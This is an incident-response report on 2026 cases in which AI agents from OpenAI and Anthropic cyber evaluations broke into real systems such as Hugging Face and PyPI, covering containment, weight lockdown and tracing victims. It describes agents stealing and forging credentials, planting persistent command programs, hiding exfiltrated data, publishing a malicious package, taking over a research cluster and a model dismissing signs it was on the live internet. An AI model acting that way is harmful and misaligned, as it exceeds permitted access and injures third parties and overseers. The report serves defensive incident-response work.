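The attack on Hugging Face continued for more than a day after many of its agents stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents in two batches stopped early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish. Agents downloaded the company's source code on 13 July. The agents still running could use the credentials and methods that others had posted. Agents had also installed programs on Hugging Face's servers that regularly checked a public dataset for new commands. OpenAI could have stopped the agents that were writing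 those commands, but only Hugging Face could remove the programs.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Cutting access protected Hugging Face but did not stop OpenAI's evaluations, and over the next six days agents attacked OpenAI's internal networks instead. The developer therefore has to stop the runs even if the attack appears to be over.

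### Files on other people's services

OpenAI reported that the agents used one of the four outside accounts to relay traffic and stage material, used another to store data, and only read from the other two. Each use calls for a different cleanup. The owner of the relay account has to shut down any connections still running through it. The owner of the storage account has to search it for stolen material. The two accounts that the agents only read from may contain nothing to delete, but the exposed credentials will work until the owners replace them.

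The agents also left material on paste sites, where anyone can post text, and on services that record incoming web requests. There may be no account holder to contact, so the developer has to ask the site's operator to remove the material, though a stranger may already have copied it.

Deleting such material too quickly can destroy investigators' best lead. OpenAI's responders preserved the publicly accessible files in the storage account before removing them, and among those files they found the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations. If they had simply asked for the files to be deleted, OpenAI might have taken longer to realise whom its models had attacked.

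Hugging Face relied even more on evidence left outside its own systems. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), quotes the company's account of how it reconstructed the attack. It recovered the agents' actions from logs on a code sandbox they had used, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters and matched them with records from its own platform. The agents had encrypted many of their files, and openly available AI models helped to decipher most of them. If the sandbox's owner had wiped it on discovering the break-in, much of this record would have been lost.

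Whether to leave a file in place depends mainly on what a stranger could do with it. Responders should remove working credentials from a public page as soon as someone has saved a copy, because anyone who finds them could use them. The copy should include the service's access records if the owner can provide them. Those records may show whether anyone else downloaded the credentials, and deleting the file or the account can erase the records. A file that outsiders cannot read can stay longer while investigators study it, if the owner agrees.

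A page that sends commands to programs on victims' machines is harder to deal with. The owner can replace it with an empty page and record which machines still request it, so that investigators can identify the remaining victims. Deleting the page would remove that way of finding them, and leaving it unchanged might let anyone able to edit it control the victims' machines.

Nobody had to make this decision about the malicious package in the Anthropic incident, because automated security systems at PyPI, the registry where the model had published it, removed it. Anthropic later gave PyPI's staff the technical traces they needed to investigate. The removal prevented new installations but did not affect the credentials that the package had already sent to a collection point set up by the model. Those credentials remained dangerous until their owner replaced them.

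### Stopping more than the suspect run

Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and soon found some in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, before identifying the three break-ins the next day. OpenAI stopped one evaluation on 19 July and extended its restrictions over the next few days as it learned more.

OpenAI had an intruder active in its systems and knew which evaluation it came from, so a narrow stop was the quickest way to interrupt the attack. Anthropic was looking at old records, some from April, so it probably had little to lose from shutting down the machines. It also did not yet know how many tests had the same fault, so any evaluation it left running could have been attacking another real company.

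The UK AI Security Institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detection. On 19 July, OpenAI had taken more than five hours after the alert to start its own shutdown. The institute may have had a much smaller system to shut down, but its response suggests that an hour is a realistic target for at least some test environments.

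Anthropic's broad stop is the better default when responders do not yet know whether the fault lies in the model, the test or a service that many tests share. If a narrow stop misses the cause, another evaluation can repeat the intrusion.

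## Deactivating the model, encrypting its weights and cutting researchers' access

Even after a developer stops every run, someone could load the model's saved weights again. In an update of 28 July 2026, OpenAI wrote about the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, "we deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access." Each measure blocks a way of using the model that the other two leave open, so a developer needs all three.

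### What each measure does

Deactivation ends all use of the model, both for inference, where it produces output with fixed weights, and in training, which changes the weights. It has to cover training because a model in reinforcement learning also acts through tools. The agents that left the first notes in Artifactory in May were being trained at the time.

To deactivate a model, staff shut down the servers that hold its weights in memory, cancel any jobs waiting to use it and remove it from the list of models that researchers can launch. The servers are usually separate from the sandbox, which only executes the model's actions. Destroying a sandbox takes away the model's tools, but the model can act again once someone connects it to another sandbox. Deactivation prevents this, though it leaves the stored weights readable.

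Encryption makes the stored files unreadable without a key. Developers commonly use one key to encrypt the weights and a second, kept inside a key-management service, to encrypt the first. To load the model, a program must have the service decrypt the first key. The service checks the program's permission and records the request. The developer then has to guard one small key instead of many large files.

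Encrypting the weights protects against someone who copies the files from a disk or a backup. It does not protect copies made before the encryption, or a model in use, because ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights to run them. An intruder who obtains the key, or the right to request it, can also read the files. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents of 19 July held tokens for the services that manage the company's secrets and cloud permissions. The report does not mention any theft of weights, but the agents might have been able to obtain a key that depended on those services. A developer should keep the key to a locked model on a system that the compromised systems cannot contact.

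Restricting research access means removing staff permissions to run the model or read its files. This guards against a common accident, in which a researcher restarts a useful model out of habit or without having heard about the incident. The developer also has to remove the permissions of automated accounts. If the software that schedules experiments can still load the weights, a researcher without access may be able to start the model by submitting a job. Another gap is that administrators can often restore their own permissions.

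### The lockdown of 23 to 29 July

OpenAI says that by 23 July all workloads involving the family of research models "were reported shut down" and that it had locked their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference on the prototype and its derivative models. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from the original research locations and began rekeying the checkpoints, but it gives no dates for these steps.

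Rekeying means replacing the encryption keys: the inner key, which encrypts the weights, and the outer key, which encrypts the inner key. If only the outer key may have leaked, staff can re-encrypt the inner key under a new outer key, which takes little time. If the inner key may have leaked, they have to re-encrypt the weights. Neither method helps against a thief who already has the old files and the old key. OpenAI does not say which method it chose or whether it has finished.

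The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile. If every workload involving the family had ended by 23 July, no training or inference on the prototype should have been left to stop two days later. The first entry may cover only some kinds of work, such as evaluations, while training continued elsewhere in the company. Or teams may have told the responders on 23 July that everything was off, and some of them were wrong. The word "reported" and the discovery of 29 July make the second explanation somewhat more likely, but OpenAI does not explain the overlap.

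The last checkpoint turned up one day after OpenAI's public statement. The statement may still have been accurate, because it referred to the prototype and the checkpoint may have belonged to another model in the family. But most readers would have concluded that nothing closely related was still running. "Low-traffic" implies that the checkpoint was still receiving requests ten days after responders began stopping the runs. OpenAI does not say who was using it or whether it had access to tools. The company could have been more careful by saying that it had locked every copy it had found and was still searching.

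It is also unclear whether the lockdown covered the other internal model, whose agents regained control of Artifactory on 19 July. OpenAI says that model is in the same family as Astra, but does not say whether this is the family it locked. This matters because the model had become an administrator of OpenAI's own research cluster.

### Finding every checkpoint, copy and derivative

A developer can lock only the files it knows about, so it needs an inventory of every checkpoint, where each copy is stored and which other models were derived from that checkpoint. Staff should keep this inventory up to date before any incident, because there can be many files. For example, a three-week training run that saves a checkpoint every four hours produces 126 checkpoints. If the developer stores each in three places, responders have 378 copies to find, and researchers may have made more for their own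 experiments.

Searching for identical files will miss some copies of the weights. A file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, changes when anyone alters the file, so a checkpoint that a researcher has compressed to run faster or trained for one more step has a different hash. Responders have to compare several kinds of records, since each has gaps.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
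|---|---|---|
| Scan of storage | Files with the expected hash, name or size | Altered or renamed copies, and disks outside the scan |
| Logs of launched jobs | Which experiments loaded the weights, and who started them | Copies that nobody has run |
| Logs of requests to models | Checkpoints still answering requests | Idle checkpoints, and quiet ones if staff check only the busiest |
| Records of training runs | Models that started from a given checkpoint | Models trained only on the prototype's outputs |
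| Records of training data | Models that learned from those outputs | Data whose origin nobody recorded |

The last two rows concern derivative models. A model trained only on the prototype's outputs may share none of its weights but still reproduce some of its behaviour. OpenAI does not say how many derivatives it stopped on 25 July or what it counted as one. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the prototype would have fed into commercial models indirectly, such as by generating training data, because this was outside their agreed scope. OpenAI also removed from their report some details about how it had trained and used the prototype. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any model on sale is a derivative.

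The search should include models that share an ancestor with the prototype. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed the infrastructure around them during a training run that contributed to the prototype. Another model built from the same run could have learned the same behavior without being a derivative of the prototype.

Responders also need to know which models were involved. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying the company had mentioned two models out of "a combination of different models". The later technical report names only two for the Hugging Face intrusion. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents to the prototype and 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

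These steps are easier when there are fewer copies of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. The recommendation was aimed mainly at preventing theft, but following it would also shorten the search for copies after an incident. OpenAI achieved some of this afterwards by moving to restricted storage.

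### Emergency access for investigators

Investigators may need to run the model after everyone else's access has been cut off. The developer should first revoke all existing permissions, including those of the people who trained the model, and then consider new requests one at a time. Each request should name the person, the checkpoint, the purpose and an end time. It should require approval from two people on different teams, at least one of whom has no stake in the model's future. The system should log the decision and everything the investigator does afterwards.

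OpenAI had described most of these controls well before the incident. Its *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* presents AccessManager, an internal service that sends each access request to authorised approvers. Several people must approve access to storage containing model weights, and permissions for sensitive resources expire after a set time. The technical report does not specify whether the prototype's lockdown uses this service.

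Joint approval protects against one careless or dishonest employee, but less well against an agent that has taken over the software recording the approvals. Approvers should therefore confirm each request by touching a security key, a small physical device, because an agent with a stolen password cannot do this.

Most investigators only need to send the model prompts and read its answers. Staff can load the weights on an isolated machine and let investigators work through it without holding the files or the decryption key. Researchers who want to study the model's internal activity can run their analysis on the same machine and take away only the results. When the access period ends, the machine has to erase the decrypted weights from its memory, because revoking the access permission alone may not end a session that is already open.

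OpenAI seems to have allowed no such access during the outside review. Wijk and colleagues could not query the prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that this left them without access to the model responsible for 95 percent of the activity. A complete lockout was sensible in late July, when OpenAI was still finding checkpoints. It was harder to justify by 16 August, the reviewers' last day on site, because they could probably have questioned the model safely on an isolated machine.

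### Encryption or deletion

Deleting the weights instead of guarding them is a poor first response. If OpenAI had deleted every copy it knew of on 28 July, it would have destroyed much of its evidence and missed the checkpoint that it found the next day.

The transcripts record what the agents did, but investigators also want to know what the model would do in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that investigators be able to run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They could then test whether an agent would have gone further and whether the developer's planned remedies address the causes.

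METR also wants to know whether such behaviour appears suddenly during training. Investigators can find out by running the same test on a series of checkpoints and seeing where the results change, but only if the developer has kept more than the final checkpoint. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests retraining a model without parts of the original data and comparing the results. The developer therefore also has to preserve the training data, the test tasks and the software that connected the model to its tools.

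Even with all of this, nobody could replay the July attack exactly, because a model's output usually varies from run to run and the attack grew out of exchanges among hundreds of agents. Investigators can more realistically measure how often the model tries to leave its sandbox under given conditions. A developer can also use the old model to test new safeguards, by checking whether its monitor recognises a model known to have caused harm.

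The law may rule out deleting the model. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, and its lawyers issue a legal hold, an instruction to suspend deletion. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when OpenAI discovered its part in it, so OpenAI had good reason to expect legal questions. Deleting the model then could have looked like destroying evidence, whatever OpenAI's motive.

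In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Such a promise might not cover a prototype like OpenAI's, which only a small number of employees used. Incident plans therefore need their own rule against deleting a model under investigation.

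The main argument for deleting the prototype's weights is that they could be stolen. A thief would have a capable and persistent hacking model and could run it without the developer's safeguards. The developer has to defend the files for as long as it keeps them, against attackers whose tools are improving. However, the damage from a theft should shrink over time, because OpenAI expects many outside models, including openly available ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. The files also become less useful as evidence once investigators have finished with them.

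Encrypting the weights lets the developer postpone deciding whether to delete them. If it later destroys every copy of the keys, the encrypted files become permanently unreadable, including forgotten backups. Unencrypted copies remain usable, so the developer still needs an inventory of all copies. A reasonable plan is to delete redundant copies as soon as the legal hold allows and keep the final checkpoint and a selection of earlier ones offline. Someone should then review at fixed intervals whether to keep them.

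### Models that customers already use

Locking the prototype inconvenienced few people because it had no customers, but withdrawing a commercial model can interrupt the work of thousands of businesses. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that developers prepare a range of responses for models already in use, including blocking particular users, admitting only approved ones, limiting how often people call the model, removing functions, forbidding certain uses and shutting the model down. The framework applies only where the developer controls access, since nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. The paper also advises developers to establish in advance, in their terms with customers, that they may take these steps.

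According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The US bill would require large developers to be technically able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. A developer would still have to find every copy, because a checkpoint missing from its inventory could keep running after such an order.

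Developers can also take a milder measure when only their own staff use a model. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI halted access to another model during a limited internal rollout, after the model repeatedly looked for ways around its sandbox. The company added evaluations based on these failures, strengthened the model's training and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before allowing restricted use again. A temporary halt was proportionate because staff had caught the behaviour during a monitored trial.

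Anthropic fully withdrew two models in June 2026, for a different reason. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the US government forced it to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* links the shutdown to government limits on access by foreign nationals. About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned a few days after that, after a suspension of roughly 18 days.

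The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model from every customer and later restore it in stages. It is a poor guide to containing a model that has broken into other systems, because cutting off customers does not stop the developer's own tests, where the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions began.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a more difficult case because it had taken part in the July intrusion and was also a public product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as having "High" cybersecurity capability under the company's risk framework. The card is dated 9 July, the day the agents first ran code in the Modal customer's application. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get further. Another copied a small part of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected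 rows of a dataset used to evaluate models.

OpenAI said in its 28 July update that "no models planned for upcoming release" had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Sol was involved, but the statement didn't cover it because it was already on the market. Forlini misread the statement, understandably, as meaning that none of the models involved was intended for public release.

OpenAI did not withdraw Sol. It reported that the incident did not affect the availability of its products, and Wijk and colleagues described Sol as publicly deployed on 26 August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* includes new assessments of Sol's capabilities and safeguards. The technical report announces no new restriction on the public version.

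OpenAI says in its defence that customers use Sol with safeguards that the July agents lacked. It explains that classifiers in the public version monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is producing it. Other systems scan certain conversations and look for unsafe patterns across several of them.

After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. A second model, which reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI tested.

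These results support keeping Sol available, but they do not show that it is safe in every setting. OpenAI ran the tests itself, and a business that builds its own software around Sol may not use the instructions that OpenAI tested. If, hypothetically, 20 percent of 50,000 runs had originally included attacks on outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 such runs. The real number in ordinary use should be far lower, because few customers set their agents impossible hacking tasks.

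Withdrawing Sol from everyone would have greatly disrupted its users, and the version they used had not caused the intrusion. Controlling the versions with safeguards removed was more urgent. OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, but such versions remained in use for legitimate purposes. In August it gave Wijk and colleagues access to Sol without the cyber classifiers, because the classifiers had obstructed their analysis of the attack. OpenAI could apply the prototype's access rules (named users, joint approval, an expiry date and a full log) to these versions too, while ordinary customers keep the protected product.

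## Reconstructing what the model did and finding everyone affected

Locking up a model does not help people whose passwords it has already copied. The developer has to find them mostly from its own records, because many of them will not have noticed anything. The work can proceed in five steps:

1. Collect the transcripts, the tool calls (the commands and requests that the model sent to other programs, with the replies) and the network logs of every run that could have reached an outside system.
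2. Extract every outside address, account name and credential.
3. Match each of them to an owner.
4. Classify the contact, from a failed attempt to control of a whole platform.
5. Follow stolen credentials and published files to second-order victims, meaning people harmed through something the model took or left behind.

### Matching traces to owners

A transcript contains the model's commands and often its reasons for them. But if a command starts a program that sends a hundred requests, the transcript may show only the command. The network log lists all hundred requests but usually not their contents, because most internet traffic is encrypted. Investigators have to match the two records by time. Dubach recommends recording model actions, tool calls, logins and network traffic on one clock in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

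Searching these records for plain-text passwords is not enough, because agents may disguise what they send. At Hugging Face, the agents split, compressed and scrambled their data. According to noze, an ordinary scan of the logs found only 25 percent of the secrets, and investigators found four times as many after reproducing the agents' scrambling key. A developer should find it easier than a victim does to unscramble the data, because the developer's transcripts may contain the program that scrambled it.

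Finding the owner can be just as hard. An internet address often leads only to a hosting company, and only that company knows which customer was using it. Relying on labels can also lead a developer to contact the wrong people. The application on Modal that the agents used as a base was labelled with the name of CyberGym, a public hacking benchmark. Dubach notes that Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July to say that an unknown third party had set up the application and given it that label.

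In Anthropic's most serious incident, the fictional company that the model had to attack shared its name with a real website. Someone searching the transcripts for unfamiliar company names would have missed the incident, because the name was part of the exercise. They would have found it in a log of connections leaving the test environment.

### Classifying the contact

Investigators need to establish whether the agent only attempted access, read data or wrote data, and whether it controlled one account or the whole platform. What the affected owners have to do depends on both. For example, an agent may write to a single customer's account, or read data across a whole platform without changing anything.

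One Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Most of the other owners probably have nothing to clean up, but investigators should read what each target sent back before they classify a contact as only an attempt. A request that looks ordinary can return credentials, as it did when this model requested a web page that its owner had left exposed.

Counting commands can also exaggerate the damage. Most of the agents' actions against Hugging Face failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request to its cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. Investigators should therefore record the effect of each command, using the service's reply and, where possible, the owner's logs.

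Investigators should classify stolen credentials separately from ordinary files, because a credential may give access to much more than the file that contained it. They should assume that someone has used it until the owner of the service it opens has checked the logins. A stolen signing key is worse, because an attacker can use it to forge new tokens, and a search for uses of the stolen passwords would miss those. OpenAI reports that an agent used a token forged with Hugging Face's key to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

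### One package and 15 systems

Anthropic's PyPI incident shows that tracing a model's actions can lead far from its original target. Claude Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It found instructions telling a fictional company's new developers to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI. The model published a malicious package under that name, expecting the company's machines to install it.

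To publish, the model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. The email providers it first tried required a phone number. Anthropic says the model looked for a free number, then tried several ways of getting money to buy one, and failed at both. It eventually found a free email provider it could use. Investigators have to examine these steps too, because each may have left an account open or involved someone else's property.

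| Trace | Owner to find | What the model did | What investigators should check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a phone number and money | The services it approached | Attempted | Replies, open accounts and any property belonging to others |
| New email address | The email provider | Created an account | Other services registered with the same address |
| Malicious package | PyPI | Published a file | Who downloaded it during the hour it was online |
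| Runs of the package | Owners of 15 systems | Ran code | Which credentials each system held |
| Credentials at the collection point | A security company | Stole and used them | What they opened, and where else they worked |
| Further infrastructure at that company | The company and anyone whose data it held there | Gained access | What the model read or changed |

The security company had no part in the exercise, and the model had no prior information about it. One of the company's scanners, which routinely installs packages from PyPI to check them for malware, ran the malicious code. The code sent the company's credentials to the model's collection point, and the model used them to enter more of the company's infrastructure. Investigators who looked only at the targets named in the exercise would have missed this company.

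Anthropic does not say how it counted the 15 systems. If it used records from the collection point, it would have missed any machine that ran the code but blocked the outgoing connection. Investigators could find some of those machines in PyPI's download records. Those records would also include many machines that downloaded the package without running it, so investigators would need to compare the two sets of records.

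Anthropic counts three affected organisations across its three July incidents, one of them the security company. Unless that company owned all 15 systems that ran the code, the count leaves out other owners. Leaving them out could be reasonable if nothing of value left their machines, but Anthropic does not say whether anything did.

The developer can usually trace credentials only as far as the service they open. The security company has to take over from there, because it knows which customers' data the model could have seen and the developer has no right to look. The developer should give the company the times, addresses and commands it needs to search its own logs.

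### The six runs in Anthropic's review

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them had led to a break-in. Reading the transcripts at five minutes each would have taken one person nearly six years of full-time work, so Anthropic used AI agents to search them.

Anthropic's prompt called the environment a simulation and did not limit where the model could look for the hidden text. All six runs involved Irregular's test environments, which had internet access that neither company knew about. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* attributes this to a setup error by Irregular, while Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic's description is fairer, because either company could have tested the connections beforehand or watched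 the logs during the runs.

| Model | Affected runs | Systems reached | Behaviour when the target appeared real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's infrastructure, including credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Recognised the system as real but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | PyPI, 15 systems and a security company's infrastructure | Suspected it was on the real internet, then decided it was not |
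| Internal research test model | 1 | One company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, found later | Not published | A third party's system | Not published for this case |

In two of its four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation because the systems showed a 2026 date and it didn't recognise the real organisations that vouched for its secure connections. When automated scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 treated them as scripted parts of the test.

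Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But it says Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its environment. The newest of the three models behaved best, though it stopped only after breaking into a company. Anthropic rightly cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Because of these differences, a search for transcripts in which the model wrote that it was attacking a real system could find the Opus 4.7 runs, but would miss a run in which the model treated the target as simulated throughout. The addresses the model contacted are better evidence of whether it reached a real system than what it wrote about them.

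### The incident the first search missed

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's system in January 2026, about three months before the earliest incident in the July disclosure. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened*, the agentic search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR.

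SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes the missed transcripts as a separate batch, so the failure seems to have happened in the first step, collecting the right records. Investigators cannot find a break-in in a run they left out, however well they analyse the others.

CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that Anthropic's preliminary assessment rated the new case no more severe than the others. Anthropic found that, to varying degrees across the four incidents, the models discounted evidence that they were on the live internet and took potentially harmful actions to complete their tasks. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic was most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5.

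Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, and found no further cases, Infosecurity Magazine reports. This makes it much less likely that Anthropic forgot another batch of transcripts, but it does not show how many cases the search missed in the transcripts it covered.

Checking a random sample by hand would help little when cases are so rare. If reviewers read 10,000 random transcripts and found no break-in, they could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That would still allow up to about 42 affected runs among 141,006.

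Anthropic could test the search better by having staff plant break-ins among ordinary transcripts and checking whether the search finds them. It could also use the network logs to list every run that contacted an outside address, then see which of those runs the search missed. This second check works even if staff are wrong about which environments had internet access, but only if the logs still exist.

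### What Hugging Face found in its own systems

After the July attack, investigators could compare a victim's record with the developer's. According to noze, Hugging Face's daily totals were 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, and 3,892 and 1,130 on the last two days. About 44 percent of the activity fell on 11 July, when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face later clarified that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, but that the agents were inside its own infrastructure for about two and a half. Investigators need to know both periods because the earlier activity can lead them to victims elsewhere.

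The agents often repeated actions that had already succeeded, probably because several were working at once or had lost track of earlier results. Investigators should group these repeats before counting victims. The security software company Elastic lists such repetition among the signs that an intruder is an AI agent, along with skilled attacks followed by malformed commands, and benchmark names in searches. Elastic also warns that an attacker's commands may appear under a legitimate service account's name, so searching for unfamiliar users will not find all the commands.

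Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the hacking tests. The agents had much broader access to the company's own data. They read operational records of searches on its dataset server, one internal database, credentials and source code. Dubach reports that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys, but that the agents still read one object containing 136 keys.

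Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets, packages or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform). Its published software matched the expected digital fingerprints, which is good evidence that the agents had not altered it.

The two companies' accounts of the source code differ. Hugging Face's review, according to noze's summary, found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches (separate lines of work). OpenAI says that an agent modified a private repository, proposed a change and triggered the repository's automatic checks, and that the proposal then closed and the branch disappeared without reaching production. The accounts are consistent if Hugging Face meant that no unauthorised change remained or shipped, which is how Dubach puts it. That is somewhat reassuring for customers, but investigators still have to record that the agent managed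 to write to the repository.

It is also unclear whether the five datasets include all the private files in OpenAI's report. The report mentions a 16 MB CyberGym archive, the 731 MB file and ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset, but doesn't match them to Hugging Face's list. The companies could settle this by comparing file identifiers.

The material the agents took on 12 July included dozens of keys for services run by other companies. Each key could give access to an account held by Hugging Face or one of its staff. OpenAI does not say whether the agents tried them all. Hugging Face had to replace the keys, and the other companies needed to check what anyone had done with them.

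### Why commercial models refused to help

Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable were the commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack. Forlini reports that they refused a large part of the task. Their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and a provider cannot simply accept the sender's explanation, because an attacker could give the same one.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider's filter inspecting each request. The company used a compressed version, partly to build a tool for exploring the log.

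Hugging Face also kept the evidence private by analyzing the logs with a model on its own machines. The logs contained working credentials, and Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it, so a commercial provider receiving them might have been the company responsible. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident, and says that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

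Hugging Face told the providers about its experience. OpenAI has since made an exception for the outside reviewers of the July attack, giving them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber classifiers. But OpenAI knew those reviewers and had arranged their visit. A company that discovers a break-in on a weekend would need the provider to have verified it already, so approval in advance would help victims more than exceptions made afterwards.

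### Other accounts in the July attack

OpenAI's technical report describes in detail two of the places the agents used outside Hugging Face, the storage account and the Modal customer's application. These are probably two of the four accounts OpenAI counted in its July update, although the report does not explicitly link them to that count.

The storage account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents found the user's password or key in a public archive of pasted text at 18:14 UTC on 9 July and uploaded their first file 45 minutes later. They kept stolen credentials, replies from other services and attack code there until 13 July. Because the agents had a valid login, Organization 1 may have had no reason to suspect a break-in.

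One GPT-5.6 agent also added a new label to an existing collection of software in that account. People who download software from the collection could also be affected if the label led them to a file from the agents. OpenAI checked whether its own systems had run a malicious file that agents had substituted for trusted software, and found no sign that they had. It does not report a similar check on downloads by people outside the company.

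On Modal, the customer's application accepted requests without a login, and agents gained full control inside its container, the isolated environment it ran in. They then used the container to query other companies' services with exposed credentials. Each of those requests leads to another service and account holder. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, the sandbox logs that Hugging Face recovered came from this container, so a victim may have held evidence that OpenAI needed for its own list of those affected.

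The total of four accounts also leaves out people on Hugging Face itself. On 10 July an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the users' accounts, and shared them with other agents. The users had exposed the credentials unknowingly and needed to hear about the exposure whether or not an agent had altered anything.

Some services helped carry stolen data although nobody had broken into them. Agents sent requests through a public screenshot service and read Hugging Face secrets from the pictures it returned. The secrets could still be there if the service keeps those pictures, so the developer should contact the service's operator too.

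### What "no evidence" is worth

OpenAI writes that it "has not identified evidence" of harm to Organization 1's data or systems beyond the use of the one account. This means that investigators found no sign of further harm in the records they examined, though readers can easily take it to mean that there was none. The strength of the finding depends on whether those records would have shown such harm.

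Let *p* be the chance, before a search, that an agent stole a particular key, and let *d* be the chance that the search would detect the theft. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of theft is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Suppose *p* is 30 percent. If the search detects a quarter of thefts, as in Hugging Face's first scan for secrets, the chance falls only to about 24 percent. If it detects 95 percent of them, the chance falls to about 2 percent.

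Investigators also have to word their findings to match what they checked. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its internal database, and network records supported this, but the finding does not cover its other systems. OpenAI's timeline for 13 July lists a large-scale theft from Hugging Face's cloud environment, including the full history of one code repository. Dubach rightly insists on separate statements about access, modification and publication, because an agent may have had permission to change software without changing it.

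For a finding to be useful, investigators should state which logs they checked, what period the logs cover and what activity they would have recorded. "We found no downloads" is a strong finding if the service logs every download and kept the logs for the whole period. If it deleted them after seven days, or never recorded downloads, investigators should say they do not know whether the model downloaded anything. The affected owner can then replace credentials as a precaution.

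### Past runs and other models

An investigation that covers only the run that set off the alarm will probably miss some of the people affected. OpenAI's look back found that on 26 May agents had discovered six publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository and set up small applications that relayed the agents' internet traffic. This happened in a different research workload, and OpenAI has no evidence that it was connected with the July attack. An investigation limited to ExploitGym would not have found the affected account holders.

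OpenAI also reviewed millions of past runs to study how seriously its models had misbehaved. Such a review is a good way to find runs that may have involved a breach, but it isn't meant to identify who was affected. Someone still has to extract the addresses and credentials from each flagged run and look for their owners. According to CNA, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites.

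The search should start with every run that used the faulty environment since the fault first appeared. In OpenAI's case, the first known file that agents wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April, 80 days before they began the campaign against Hugging Face. Investigators should then check where else the same models had access to tools, and which other models used the same environment. Checking only the newest or most capable model would have missed most of Anthropic's incidents, because the three in July involved three different models and the fourth involved an older one.

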